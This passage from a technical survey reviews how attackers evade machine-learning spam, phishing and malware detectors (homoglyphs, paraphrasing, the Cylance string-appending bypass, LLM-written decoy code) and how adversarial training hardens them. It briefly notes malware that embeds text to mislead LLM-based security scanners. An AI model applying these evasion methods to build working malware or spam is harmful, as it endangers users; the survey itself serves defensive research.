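The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The original BERT already detected 94% to 97% of spam with visible changes, so the limited training could add little there. Among changes that can reach a phone, only homoglyphs were both a serious weakness of the original BERT and absent from the limited training. That training closed about two thirds of the gap on homoglyphs, but one message in five still got through.

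The researchers tested the retrained models on altered messages they had generated earlier. A spammer with access to the new model could look for changes that get past it, and might succeed more often.

They also combined filters, reasoning that a change that fools one model may not fool another that splits text differently. Under their "minority rule", a message counts as spam if any filter flags it, so the spammer has to evade all of them. A majority rule requires more than half of the filters to flag the message, so the spammer can ignore some of them.

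The best small group combined an LSTM, a word-based model called fastText and the BERT version with limited training. Under the minority rule, it detected 88.6% of spam with homoglyphs, compared with 79.7% for that BERT version alone. The same group detected only 48.6% under the majority rule, because the other two models often outvoted BERT.

However, any one filter in the group can also block a legitimate message. The group wrongly flagged 2.94% of legitimate messages, about the same as the LSTM alone. A group of all seven classifiers, without the extra training for BERT, wrongly flagged 11.36%.

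These rates matter more when spam is rare. If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are spam, the share of flagged messages that really are spam is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi}{\text{TPR} \cdot \pi + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \pi)}$$

where TPR is the share of spam detected and FPR is the share of legitimate messages wrongly flagged. Salman and colleagues calculate that, with 5% spam, the BERT model trained on every change has a precision of 86%. The same formula gives 64% for the group of three and 32% for the group of seven. With the larger group, about two of every three blocked messages would be legitimate.

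A defender who knows that spammers use homoglyphs (look-alike characters) would do better to train on them, since the fully trained BERT detects more of this spam with fewer false alarms. The defender could also convert these characters to ordinary letters before scoring, though this requires care in languages that normally use them. Combining filters is more useful against changes nobody has anticipated.

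### Rewriting the whole message

A spammer can also write the same offer in completely different words. Edit distance can't show whether such a paraphrase keeps the meaning, since a good one may share only the link with the original. Embedding similarity can identify candidates, but a person has to confirm that the price, the product and the requested action are the same.

Rewriting a spam message changes many features at once. It can remove words that indicate spam, as cross-substitution does, and add words that are common in legitimate mail, as a good-word attack does, while still reading naturally. Defences that correct spelling or convert unusual characters don't help, because the rewritten text has no misspellings or unusual characters to fix.

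In a related test, Hotoğlu and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 to write 500 spam emails and 500 legitimate ones, then ran them through six filters trained on the Enron collection. DistilBERT classified 71.0% of the emails correctly. The other five filters classified 32.2% to 45.6% correctly, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-3.5 wrote these emails from scratch instead of modifying spam that the filters had detected, so there is no attack success rate to calculate. The paper also uses its error categories inconsistently, so it is unclear how much of the spam got through. On one reading, the LSTM caught 86% of the generated spam but also flagged 94% of the legitimate emails. On the other, it caught 6% of the spam and flagged 14% of the legitimate emails. If the first reading is right, the filters mostly failed by blocking legitimate emails, which doesn't help a spammer.

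The filters had also been trained on old emails, while the generated emails mentioned recent products and used a different style. The filters might also have misclassified human-written emails on the same subjects. To measure the effect of paraphrasing alone, researchers would need to rewrite spam that a filter had caught, confirm that readers still understood the offer, and count how many rewritten messages passed the filter.

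A successful paraphrase might resemble the unaltered spam texts that Salman and colleagues' filters missed. They sorted a sample of 200 spam messages missed by the free models into categories. Promotions made up 54.8% of the messages missed when the models were combined by majority vote, often with the offer mixed into otherwise ordinary text, and 36.0% of those missed by the phone apps. These are shares of the missed spam, so they partly reflect how common promotions are. But Salman and colleagues also found that the models handled obvious spam well and had trouble with long messages and with indirect offers that avoided the usual keywords.

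## Do real attackers use these methods?

The question combines three claims: that someone can evade a commercial detector, that criminals do evade such detectors, and that they do it by optimising files or messages against a model. People often present evidence for one claim as evidence for another, although the support for the third is much weaker than for the first two.

### Evading a commercial product

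In July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could get malware past Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. Skylight had studied how the product extracted features and found that its model relied heavily on text strings and strongly favoured one harmless program. Skylight copied strings from that program and appended them to malicious files. In a summary reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Skylight claimed that this worked for all of the top ten malware of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384 files.

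The appended text did not change the malware's behavior, and the same strings worked on many files, much like the universal perturbations described earlier. Skylight found these strings by studying the product and does not mention gradients in its summary. SC Media traces the model's preference to Cylance's programmers, who had whitelisted some of the harmless program's files, perhaps to avoid false alarms.

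*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, a US group that publishes reports on software flaws, gives a reported success rate of about 85% of the malicious files tested. Cylance's internal tests found a rate of 50%. Neither figure is strictly an attack success rate, because the advisory doesn't give the number of files that the product had flagged before they were modified. According to the advisory, finding a successful bypass would take little effort at either rate.

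Skylight did not tell Cylance about the flaw before publishing, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). Cylance disputed the term "universal bypass" and released a fix three days later. The fix added controls against manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

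Cylance considered the problem fully solved. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop Skylight's particular strings and make similar attacks harder, but thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave attackers enough freedom to evade the detector. It inferred this from attacks on image recognition, and acknowledged in its advisory that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files restricts attackers more than that of images. Later attacks on Windows programs, such as those that only use parts of the file the loader ignores, support its view.

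Attacks have also worked on deployed products other than Cylance's. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites earlier work that defeated phishing detectors from Google and Bitdefender. In the tests of SMS filters and DroidBreaker's tests on VirusTotal, some deployed products missed altered samples, though many still caught them.

### What the evasion competitions measured

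The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) began in 2019. Contestants had to alter malware so that it evaded machine-learning detectors and still worked (CUJO AI, *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*). Hyrum Anderson, who had introduced the reinforcement-learning attack on Windows malware, was one of the two organisers. The 2020 competition added a track for defenders, who submitted their own detectors.

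The 2021 competition added phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away passwords or other information. Contestants had to alter phishing pages without changing how they looked in a browser, according to *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) by the security company CUJO AI. CUJO AI built the phishing detectors only for this competition, as its partner MRG Effitas explains, so the results do not show that anyone evaded a deployed phishing filter. They are better evidence of how skilled people attack a detector when they can choose their methods.

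*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) analysed the phishing entries. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of web pages and phishing.

Research papers usually measure the efficiency of a black-box attack by the number of queries it needs, and by that measure the winners' attack was almost twice as efficient as the third-placed team's. But it took longer, so a criminal who needs a page online today might prefer the third-placed team's attack. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

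### How criminals get past filters

*A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that criminals evade deployed defences. It examines phishing messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months. Each message had passed every security layer its company used, and the recipient had recognised it as phishing. Most belonged to small campaigns, which give automated systems little data to learn from. Many of the websites they led to used domains that had existed long before the messages arrived.

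The study's sample consists only of messages that got through, so it cannot be used to calculate an evasion rate. The sample also leaves out phishing that recipients failed to recognise, which may have been the most successful.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, a deep-learning system in daily use. In July 2022, the detector gave low-confidence classifications to about 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found low-effort tricks that attackers had known for decades.

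*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* later described these as more than 9,000 phishing websites that "evaded a commercial detector". But in the original account, the detector was uncertain about the samples and they went to experts for review, so they did not necessarily reach a victim. Still, this uncertainty helps an attacker if it delays a decision or the experts cannot keep up.

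### Do criminals optimise against a model?

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for real incidents caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations and found none. The database includes Skylight's account of the Cylance bypass, but that was a demonstration by researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues also examined the phishing samples and found no sign that the attackers had used gradients.

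This is weak evidence that such attacks never happen. A defender who finds unused bytes at the end of a malicious file usually cannot tell whether the attacker chose them with a gradient, by trial and error, or by copying another file. A successful attack may also go unnoticed. On the poster for their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that real attackers may compute gradients after all, but that nobody can prove it yet. They call for forensic methods that could distinguish gradient-based attacks from others.

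The poster's economic argument is more persuasive. An attacker will choose the method that works with the least effort, and old tricks still work. Commercial detectors are usually closed, and some are invisible to attackers, who may not know whether machine learning played any part in a decision. The poster also quotes an industry view that building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious common mark is harder than the optimisation. The broken files and apps described earlier show how difficult it is to build such a tool.

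*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no concrete evidence exists of a real attacker using gradients to evade a system that detects intrusions in network traffic. The paper is therefore not independent confirmation of that claim.

An attacker can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that uses the gradient to find promising positions in a file, then tries several changes and keeps the best. It suggests that a real adversary might choose the changes at random instead, but otherwise do the same. If criminals test variants against an antivirus product and keep the ones it does not detect, they are running a slow black-box attack.

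### Language models that rewrite or disguise

Language models make it easier to produce variants. Threat reports from 2025 and 2026 describe attackers using these models to hide malicious code, but most of the reports document attempts rather than successful evasion.

Microsoft (2025) describes a phishing campaign it detected on 18 August 2025. The emails appeared to share a PDF, but the attachment was an image file containing a script that sent the reader to a phishing site. The file included an invisible imitation of a business dashboard and hid the script's instructions in ordinary business vocabulary. Microsoft's AI assistant for security analysts flagged the code as probably written by a language model, based on its wordy names, generic comments and needlessly complicated structure.

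The campaign was an attempt that Microsoft blocked, and the use of a language model is an inference from the style of the code. Because Microsoft was reporting on an attack that its own product had caught, we can't learn much from this case about how often similar disguises succeed.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, malware designed to get new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model. One variant requested a complete rewrite every hour. This would have been an automated functionality-preserving attack, but in the samples Google examined, the malware's author had disabled the function that would replace the old code. Google classed PROMPTFLUX as experimental and found no ability to compromise a victim's device or network. The case therefore does not document even an attempt against a real target.

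The same report lists malware that attackers had used in real operations. PROMPTSTEAL, which Google attributes to a Russian state-backed group, queried a language model for the commands it needed to collect documents in Ukraine, so the commands did not have to be in the program. FRUITSHELL contained text intended to mislead security systems based on language models. Google does not report how often either evaded a detector.

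The HONESTCUE malware is the closest case to systematic testing against detectors. According to the February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, it requested code for its next stage from Gemini and ran it in memory without saving it as a file, so a detector that only reads files has less to examine. One VirusTotal user had submitted many slightly different samples. Google thinks the malware was probably still a proof of concept and that this person may have been testing antivirus products. If so, they were searching with queries, as in the black-box attacks described earlier, but by hand, and nothing indicates how well it worked.

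By May 2026, attackers were using code disguised by language models against real targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) links two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, to attacks on Ukrainian organisations. Both contained large amounts of harmless code that a language model had apparently written as a decoy. LONGSTREAM, for example, checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places, and CANFAIL's source code had comments marking the unused blocks. Adding code that does nothing useful is a permitted transformation, similar to adding good words to spam. But Google's account gives no detection results and no indication that the attackers chose the additions by their effect on a model's score.

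Ynet's *גוגל*, a Hebrew news article about the September edition that followed, describes a criminal group that found a way to hide malicious code from scanners based on language models, but the article gives no success rate. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) says that attackers use AI to make malware harder to detect, but that many of their AI techniques are still being tested. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets.

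The November 2026 edition describes a system that found and exploited software vulnerabilities without a human involved, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. The group's chief analyst said that attackers still mostly exploit known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. Automating break-ins is different from optimising a file to evade a detector.

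### What other layers do to a success rate

An attack that evades one classifier may still fail, because most products and organisations use several kinds of defence. Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response also depends on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped, and may never get the clear verdicts needed for even a 20-query search.

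Suppose 90% of originally detected files evade a classifier after alteration, and 30% of the same altered files evade all the other layers. If $a$ and $b$ are these two shares, the share $s$ that evades everything must satisfy

$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

Multiplying $a$ by $b$ gives the exact share only if evading the classifier and evading the other layers are independent.

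| Evade the classifier | Evade the other layers | Evade everything, lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 20% | 27% | 30% |
| 50% | 30% | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 90% | 5% | 0% | 4.5% | 5% |

In these examples, a 90% success rate against the classifier can therefore correspond to anywhere from 0% to 30% against the whole system. Improving the classifier may not lower the success rate against the whole system, because in the second row, the 30% of files that evade the other layers could all be among the 50% that still evade the classifier.

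The alteration can also change how well the other layers work. Signatures of a whole file no longer match after any change, even if the attacker only re-signs an Android app. A signature for a piece of malicious code still matches if the attacker only adds unused bytes elsewhere.

Behaviour monitoring, like dynamic analysis, judges what a program does when it runs, so changing only unused parts of the file does not evade it. An attacker can add harmless actions, as Tarallo does, or try to delay the harmful ones, but this is a different attack from the one that fooled the file classifier.

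Reputation systems judge where a file, message or link comes from. In the campaign that Microsoft blocked, the attachment led to a domain already linked to phishing, and rewording the attachment could not change that. The emails were also addressed to their own sender, with the real recipients hidden. The disguise counted against the attackers too, because Microsoft treats hidden code as a sign of possible malice. Even after a message passes the first check, Microsoft's email service can check a link again when the recipient clicks it, and can remove the message after delivery.

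If several layers can each block a file, the attacker has to evade all of them, but a component that can exempt a file from blocking gives the attacker another target. Cylance's whitelisting was apparently meant to reduce false alarms, and Skylight used the bias this created to get malware through. The CERT Coordination Center recommended keeping signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and adding separate checks in email servers, web proxies and network monitors. Such combinations reduce the number of successful attacks but do not stop them all, since the phishing messages that employees reported at five companies had passed every layer in place there.

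## Does training on altered examples protect a detector?

Adversarial training needs altered examples, and the defender has to decide how to make them. The min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues works with any set of changes. With an l_p ball, the defender can generate a thousand altered vectors in seconds. Permitted transformations produce more realistic examples, but the defender may have to build each altered file and run it to check that it still works.

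Training on unrealistic examples can make a detector flag harmless apps without stopping real attacks. The small linear detector from earlier sections gives the malicious app a score of 3.0. The evasion that changes the fewest features removes the two that the malware needs to work, which leaves only the detector's constant of −0.5. Suppose the defender adds this stripped app to the training data as malware, and the detector's constant rises to 0.2 as a result. The detector now flags the stripped app, but it also flags every harmless app that has none of the features it scores. The working malware now scores 3.7, so the attacker can still evade detection with ten harmless additions instead of eight.

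### Cheap examples against realistic attacks

How much a defender loses by training on unrealistic examples instead of realistic ones depends on the task. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the two on seven datasets: three of text, three of network traffic from botnets (groups of infected computers that criminals control remotely) and one of Windows malware. Each attack supplied the same number of training examples. The realistic attacks took from 3.8 times as long as the unrealistic ones, when replacing words with synonyms, to 22,650 times as long, when altering Windows programs.

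The low-compute attack was projected gradient descent with an l_2 bound for botnets and malware, and DeepWordBug, which changes characters in the most influential words, for text. The realistic attack for text was TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. For botnets it was FENCE, which changes traffic features while keeping the relations between them. For malware it was AIMED, which alters Windows programs with a genetic algorithm and runs them in a sandbox. The table shows the share of realistic altered examples that each detector classified correctly.

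| Task | Realistic attack | No hardening | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet Neris | FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet Rbot | FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet Virut | FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
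| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples, which take less computation to generate, protected botnet detectors as well as training on realistic ones. It helped text classifiers a little and malware detectors hardly at all. The malware test used only files that the detector had originally flagged, so every altered file it misclassified was a successful attack. Training on the realistic files generated by AIMED cut that attack's success rate from 23.8% to 4.8%. MoEvA2 generates feature vectors that satisfy the known constraints on malware features but may not correspond to a working program. Training on those left AIMED's success rate at 24.2%, slightly higher than with no hardening.

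Dyrmishi and colleagues quadrupled the number of unrealistic training examples for text and malware detectors, but neither kind of detector came close to being as well protected as one trained on realistic examples.

Training on altered examples usually did little harm to ordinary performance. The largest drop in accuracy on unaltered text was 3.9 percentage points, for offensive tweets after training on DeepWordBug's examples. The malware detector's accuracy rose from 90.6% to 91.2% after training on AIMED's files. For botnets, the paper reports the AUC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious example above a random harmless one. Training on easily generated examples lowered the AUC by no more than 1.2 points, while training on realistic ones lowered it by 8.1 points on Virut, from 80.0% to 71.9%. The easily generated examples were the better choice on that dataset.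 The Rbot result means less, because that detector's AUC was only 63.5% before hardening, and guessing would give 50%.

The text results may not carry over to spam filters, because none of the three text datasets contains spam. Dyrmishi and colleagues also class DeepWordBug as unrealistic, partly because a proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of its successful examples, compared with 7.3% of TextFooler's. But spammers do misspell words, and training on misspellings and look-alike characters helped the SMS filters described earlier.

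### Why the cheap examples worked for botnets

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by where each attack moves an example. They measure direction with the cosine similarity between the two attacks' changes to the same example. For distance they define a quantity called aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the altered version of $x$, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest real example that the detector correctly places in the class the attacker wants. If the nearest benign file is 10 units away and the attack moves the malware by 5, the aggressiveness is 0.5. Dividing by this distance makes datasets with different scales comparable.

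| Dataset | Cosine similarity of cheap and realistic changes | Aggressiveness, cheap | Aggressiveness, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Botnet Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Botnet Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Botnet Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware (gradient attack) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

For malware, MoEvA2 and AIMED have little in common. Their changes point in directions about 67 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.39), and AIMED moved files about 2,000 times as far on average. There is no reason to expect a detector trained to resist tiny changes in one direction to resist huge changes in another. The exact distance is doubtful, though, because the paper reports a standard deviation of 629 for MoEvA2, which is impossible for distances that average 0.02, and a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED. If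 the two standard deviations were swapped, a few extreme files may account for most of AIMED's average.

The two text attacks are about as similar in direction as the two botnet attacks, and more similar in distance, so neither measure explains why training on examples that take little compute to make worked so much better for botnets than for text. Two other findings help explain the difference. On positive film reviews, TextFooler's examples were 72% more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so many of them lay in areas that training on DeepWordBug's examples never covered. On Neris, both botnet attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. A detector that stops relying on that feature blocks both attacks, whereas a language model that processes whole sentences probably has no comparable single weakness.

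The training methods also differed. The botnet detectors received fresh altered examples throughout training, while Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained the malware detector on a fixed batch. That detector was a random forest, which has no gradient, so they used a neural network as a surrogate to generate the examples that take little compute. Some of the failure on malware could be due to the mismatch between the network and the forest.

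### Weighting the norm

If uniform l_p examples fail because they point the wrong way, a defender can try to reshape the ball while keeping the speed of gradient search. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual bound on the change $\delta$ with

$$\|\Omega\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix that the defender chooses before training. If $\Omega$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary l_p bound. If it is diagonal, each feature gets its own weight, and a larger weight means a smaller permitted change. With two features, weights of 2 and 1.25 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the first feature can change by up to 0.5 on its own and the second by up to 0.8.

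Erdemir and colleagues compare radii of 0.5 and 0.8 in an example with points on a plane. A circle of radius 0.5 around every training point leaves the detector exposed to larger vertical changes. With a radius of 0.8, circles around points of opposite classes overlap horizontally, so the detector cannot classify everything in them correctly and loses accuracy on unaltered examples. An ellipse that extends 0.5 horizontally and 0.8 vertically from its centre covers the vertical changes without the overlap.

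The defender can choose $\Omega$ in several ways:

- **By importance.** Each weight is inversely proportional to the feature's correlation with the correct label, or to its Shapley value, a measure of how much the feature contributes to the model's output. Training therefore makes the largest changes to the features that matter most to the decision.
- **By expert knowledge.** Training changes only the features that known attacks can affect and leaves the others alone.
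- **By covariance.** The matrix satisfies $\Omega^\top\Omega = \Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies in real data and which features vary together. With $p = 2$, the size of a change is then its Mahalanobis distance, $\sqrt{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$.

Suppose a file's size and its number of readable strings each have a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling, and a correlation of 0.8. Raising both by 1 has the same l_2 size, 1.41, as raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1, but the Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 3.16. A Mahalanobis limit of 2 allows the first change, which fits the correlation, and excludes the second. Erdemir and colleagues calculate the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ either from all the training data or from the harmless examples alone. Using only the harmless examples favours changes that resemble the differences between harmless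 files, which are the changes an attacker wants to make.

For Windows malware, Erdemir and colleagues trained neural networks on EMBER's features and tested them on 9,000 sets of altered files made with attacks from an evasion competition. The training changes had the same average l_2 size for every method. Every weighted version detected more altered malware than uniform training did at every size tested. The expert version did best overall, but it had an advantage because the test attacks add bytes to a file and affect only three groups of features, and it was trained on changes to exactly those groups. The version based on the covariance of harmless files didn't use that knowledge, yet came closest to the expert version at all but the largest size. Clean accuracy fell slightly as the training changes grew. Beyond a certain size, both clean accuracy and detection of altered files declined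 for every version except the expert one.

The PDF results show how much of the benefit comes from the weighting itself:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered files | Altered malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.52% | 11.1% |
| Uniform l_2 changes | 97.64% | 87.4% |
| Changes weighted by covariance of harmless files | 97.83% | 92.9% |

The altered PDFs came from EvadeML, the genetic attack by Xu and colleagues described earlier. Uniform training accounted for most of the drop in evasions, and the weighting reduced the remaining evasions by a little under half. But the error rate on unaltered files rose from about 0.5% to 2.2%. Erdemir and colleagues took the altered samples from an existing collection, so they apparently did not run EvadeML against the hardened networks to search for weaknesses.

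The credit test used a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants and 155 applications altered by an attack designed to make inconspicuous changes. Weighted training beat uniform training at every size of training change, and accuracy on unaltered applications fell as those changes grew.

The spam test concerns Twitter accounts, not messages. Its 31 features include the number of followers and the number of posts per day. Weighted training again did better at every size against an attack that uses an explanation of the detector's decisions. Erdemir and colleagues also tried standard image attacks, including one called DeepFool:

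| Average size of training changes | Clean accuracy, uniform | Clean accuracy, weighted | DeepFool examples detected, uniform | DeepFool examples detected, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.6% | 91.9% | 39.3% | 51.7% |
| 0.5 | 87.1% | 87.8% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| 1.5 | 86.0% | 87.0% | 64.5% | 98.4% |

The weighted detector resisted more attacks and made slightly fewer ordinary errors. But the experiment treated every feature as continuous, even whole numbers such as follower counts, so the altered vectors may not describe any possible account.

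A weighted norm, like any norm, cannot allow an attacker to add a feature while forbidding its removal. The covariance also describes how files usually vary, which can differ from what an attacker can do. For example, an attacker can easily append a huge block of unused bytes, even though such a change is unusual.

### Keeping the features that malware needs

A simpler correction is to stop the training attack from changing features that the malware depends on. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) calls a feature conserved if changing it alone breaks the malicious function. The two needed features in the linear example are conserved. In a malicious PDF, the tag that marks a script may also be conserved, because removing it can stop the script from running.

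Tong and colleagues hardened four PDF detectors by repeated retraining. They attacked the current detector with every malicious training example, added the resulting vectors to the training data, retrained, and continued until the attack found nothing new or they reached a set number of rounds. They did this once with EvadeML, which alters real files, and once with an attack that changes feature vectors directly. Then they ran EvadeML against the retrained detectors.

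Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, use features that record which paths exist in a PDF's tree of objects, 6,087 for SL2013 and 961 for Hidost. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of the content and metadata, such as file size and keyword counts. Training on altered feature vectors protected both versions of PDFRate but did not adequately protect SL2013 and Hidost. When Tong and colleagues held the conserved features fixed during the same training, it protected those two as well. The PDFRate result fits that of Erdemir and colleagues, who used the same 135 features and found that even uniform training helped a great deal.

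A likely reason for the difference is that a vector attack on a structural detector can delete the path to the malicious script, leaving the document harmless. The detector is then trained on evasions that no attacker could use, as in the linear example.

Conserved features are hard to find from the data alone. A feature can be common in malware because one criminal's software happens to produce it, and the malware may work without it. Tong and colleagues report that standard statistical methods failed to identify the conserved features, and developed an algorithm to extract them automatically.

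They also tested the hardened detectors on other attacks that alter real PDFs. Detectors trained on EvadeML resisted EvadeML but were fragile against the others. Detectors trained on vectors with the conserved features fixed resisted all of them, even attacks that changed features on the conserved list. Realism was not enough because EvadeML's examples, though working files, covered only the evasions that one attack tends to produce. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested their malware detector only against the attack that had supplied its realistic training examples, so their 95.2% figure does not show whether the detector would resist other attacks.

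### Training through permitted transformations

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that a defender should train on all the changes an attacker can really make, and only those. They think training on impossible changes wastes effort and may weaken a detector against real ones. They put this into practice with AutoRobust, which uses reinforcement learning to harden a component of a commercial antivirus product. The component reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox, such as the files it opened, the registry keys it changed and the system functions it called.

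The agent can add entries to any part of a report and replace most existing entries, because malware can use a different file name and still work. It cannot remove entries, because that would require rewriting the program, or replace system functions, because that might break the program. If a program writes a file and later runs it, the agent has to change the name in both places. After each round of attacks, the defender retrains the detector on a mixture of original and altered reports. A full run takes 15 rounds.

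A detector can learn to resist one agent and remain vulnerable to others. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues therefore trained a new agent from scratch against each finished detector, using reports they had held back. They allowed the agent 1,000 or 2,000 changes per report, although an average report has about 1,000 entries.

| Detector's task | Training | Attack success, 1,000 changes | Attack success, 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
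|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Malware or harmless | Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Malware or harmless | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |
| Which malware family | Ordinary | 100% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Which malware family | Gradient-based | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Which malware family | AutoRobust | 0.0% | 0.5% | 98.8% |

Gradient-based training made hardly any difference, while AutoRobust removed almost all evasion without lowering accuracy on unaltered examples. This may be because AutoRobust changed what the detectors relied on. Before hardening, the detector that separates malware from harmless programs depended heavily on files, which an attacker can rename. Over the 15 rounds, it gave less weight to files and more to registry keys and system functions. The detector that identifies malware families came to rely most on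 system functions, the only kind of entry that the agent could not replace.

Training on altered examples did not lower accuracy on unaltered programs, but this may not hold for a product in use. The 17,600 malicious programs came from only three families, chosen because they stay active without an internet connection, so they are probably easier to tell from harmless software than the malware customers encounter.

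The agent also edited reports, not programs. Running every altered program for 150 seconds would have taken about seven years on the researchers' equipment, compared with 45 hours for editing the reports. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built a proof of concept that makes such changes while a program runs, and checked a handful of cases by hand. They point out that a defender has an advantage over an attacker, who needs a working program, because the defender needs only the vector or report that such a program would produce.

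### Learning from many different evasions

*REPLICANT*, whose attack on Android detectors inserts pieces of code from benign apps, extends this approach to seven classifiers. For hardening, it gives the agent full knowledge of the detector, because defenders fully know their own models. In each of 15 rounds, a new agent learns to evade the current detector, and the defender adds every evasive example from the agent's training run to the detector's training data. Later agents train for longer because the detector gets harder to evade each round. With a fixed amount of training, the number of new examples dropped sharply after five rounds.

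The other method in the comparison trains on examples from the greedy transplantation attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which always picks the gadget that lowers the score most. Both kinds of hardened detector were then tested against both attacks. The percentages are attack success rates, measured only on malware that all seven classifiers had originally detected.

| Classifier | Hardened with agent: agent attacks | Hardened with agent: greedy attacks | Hardened with greedy: agent attacks | Hardened with greedy: greedy attacks |
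|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (linear) | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Mean | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Hardening the detectors with the agent kept the mean success rate of both attacks below 17%. The agent's mean success rate was more than five times as high against detectors hardened with the greedy attack as against those hardened with the agent. But even after hardening with the agent, HCC, a neural network, still missed 51.2% of the malware altered by the greedy attack.

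*REPLICANT* attributes the difference to variety. The greedy attack always makes the same choice in the same situation, so its examples use few gadgets, and the detector learns to resist those. An agent in training tries many combinations, including inefficient ones, and the detector learns from all that succeed. After greedy hardening, greedy attacks succeeded against the random forest only 7.8% of the time, but the agent found other combinations that succeeded 77.4% of the time. Tong and colleagues had earlier found the same weakness in PDF detectors trained on a single attack.

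The better protection initially reduced ordinary performance more, as measured by the F1 score, which is high only when a detector both catches most malware and raises few false alarms. In the first month after training, the mean F1 score was 80.4 without hardening, 77.3 with greedy hardening and 74.8 with the agent. Sec-SVM fell from 78.7 to 60.8 with the agent, which would be hard to accept in a product. Over three years the order reversed, and the averages were 26.7 without hardening, 27.8 with greedy hardening and 29.5 with the agent. The altered examples seem to have helped some detectors recognise later malware, but all three averages are poor because detectors that aren't updated quickly become less effective.

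### Keeping the protection as malware changes

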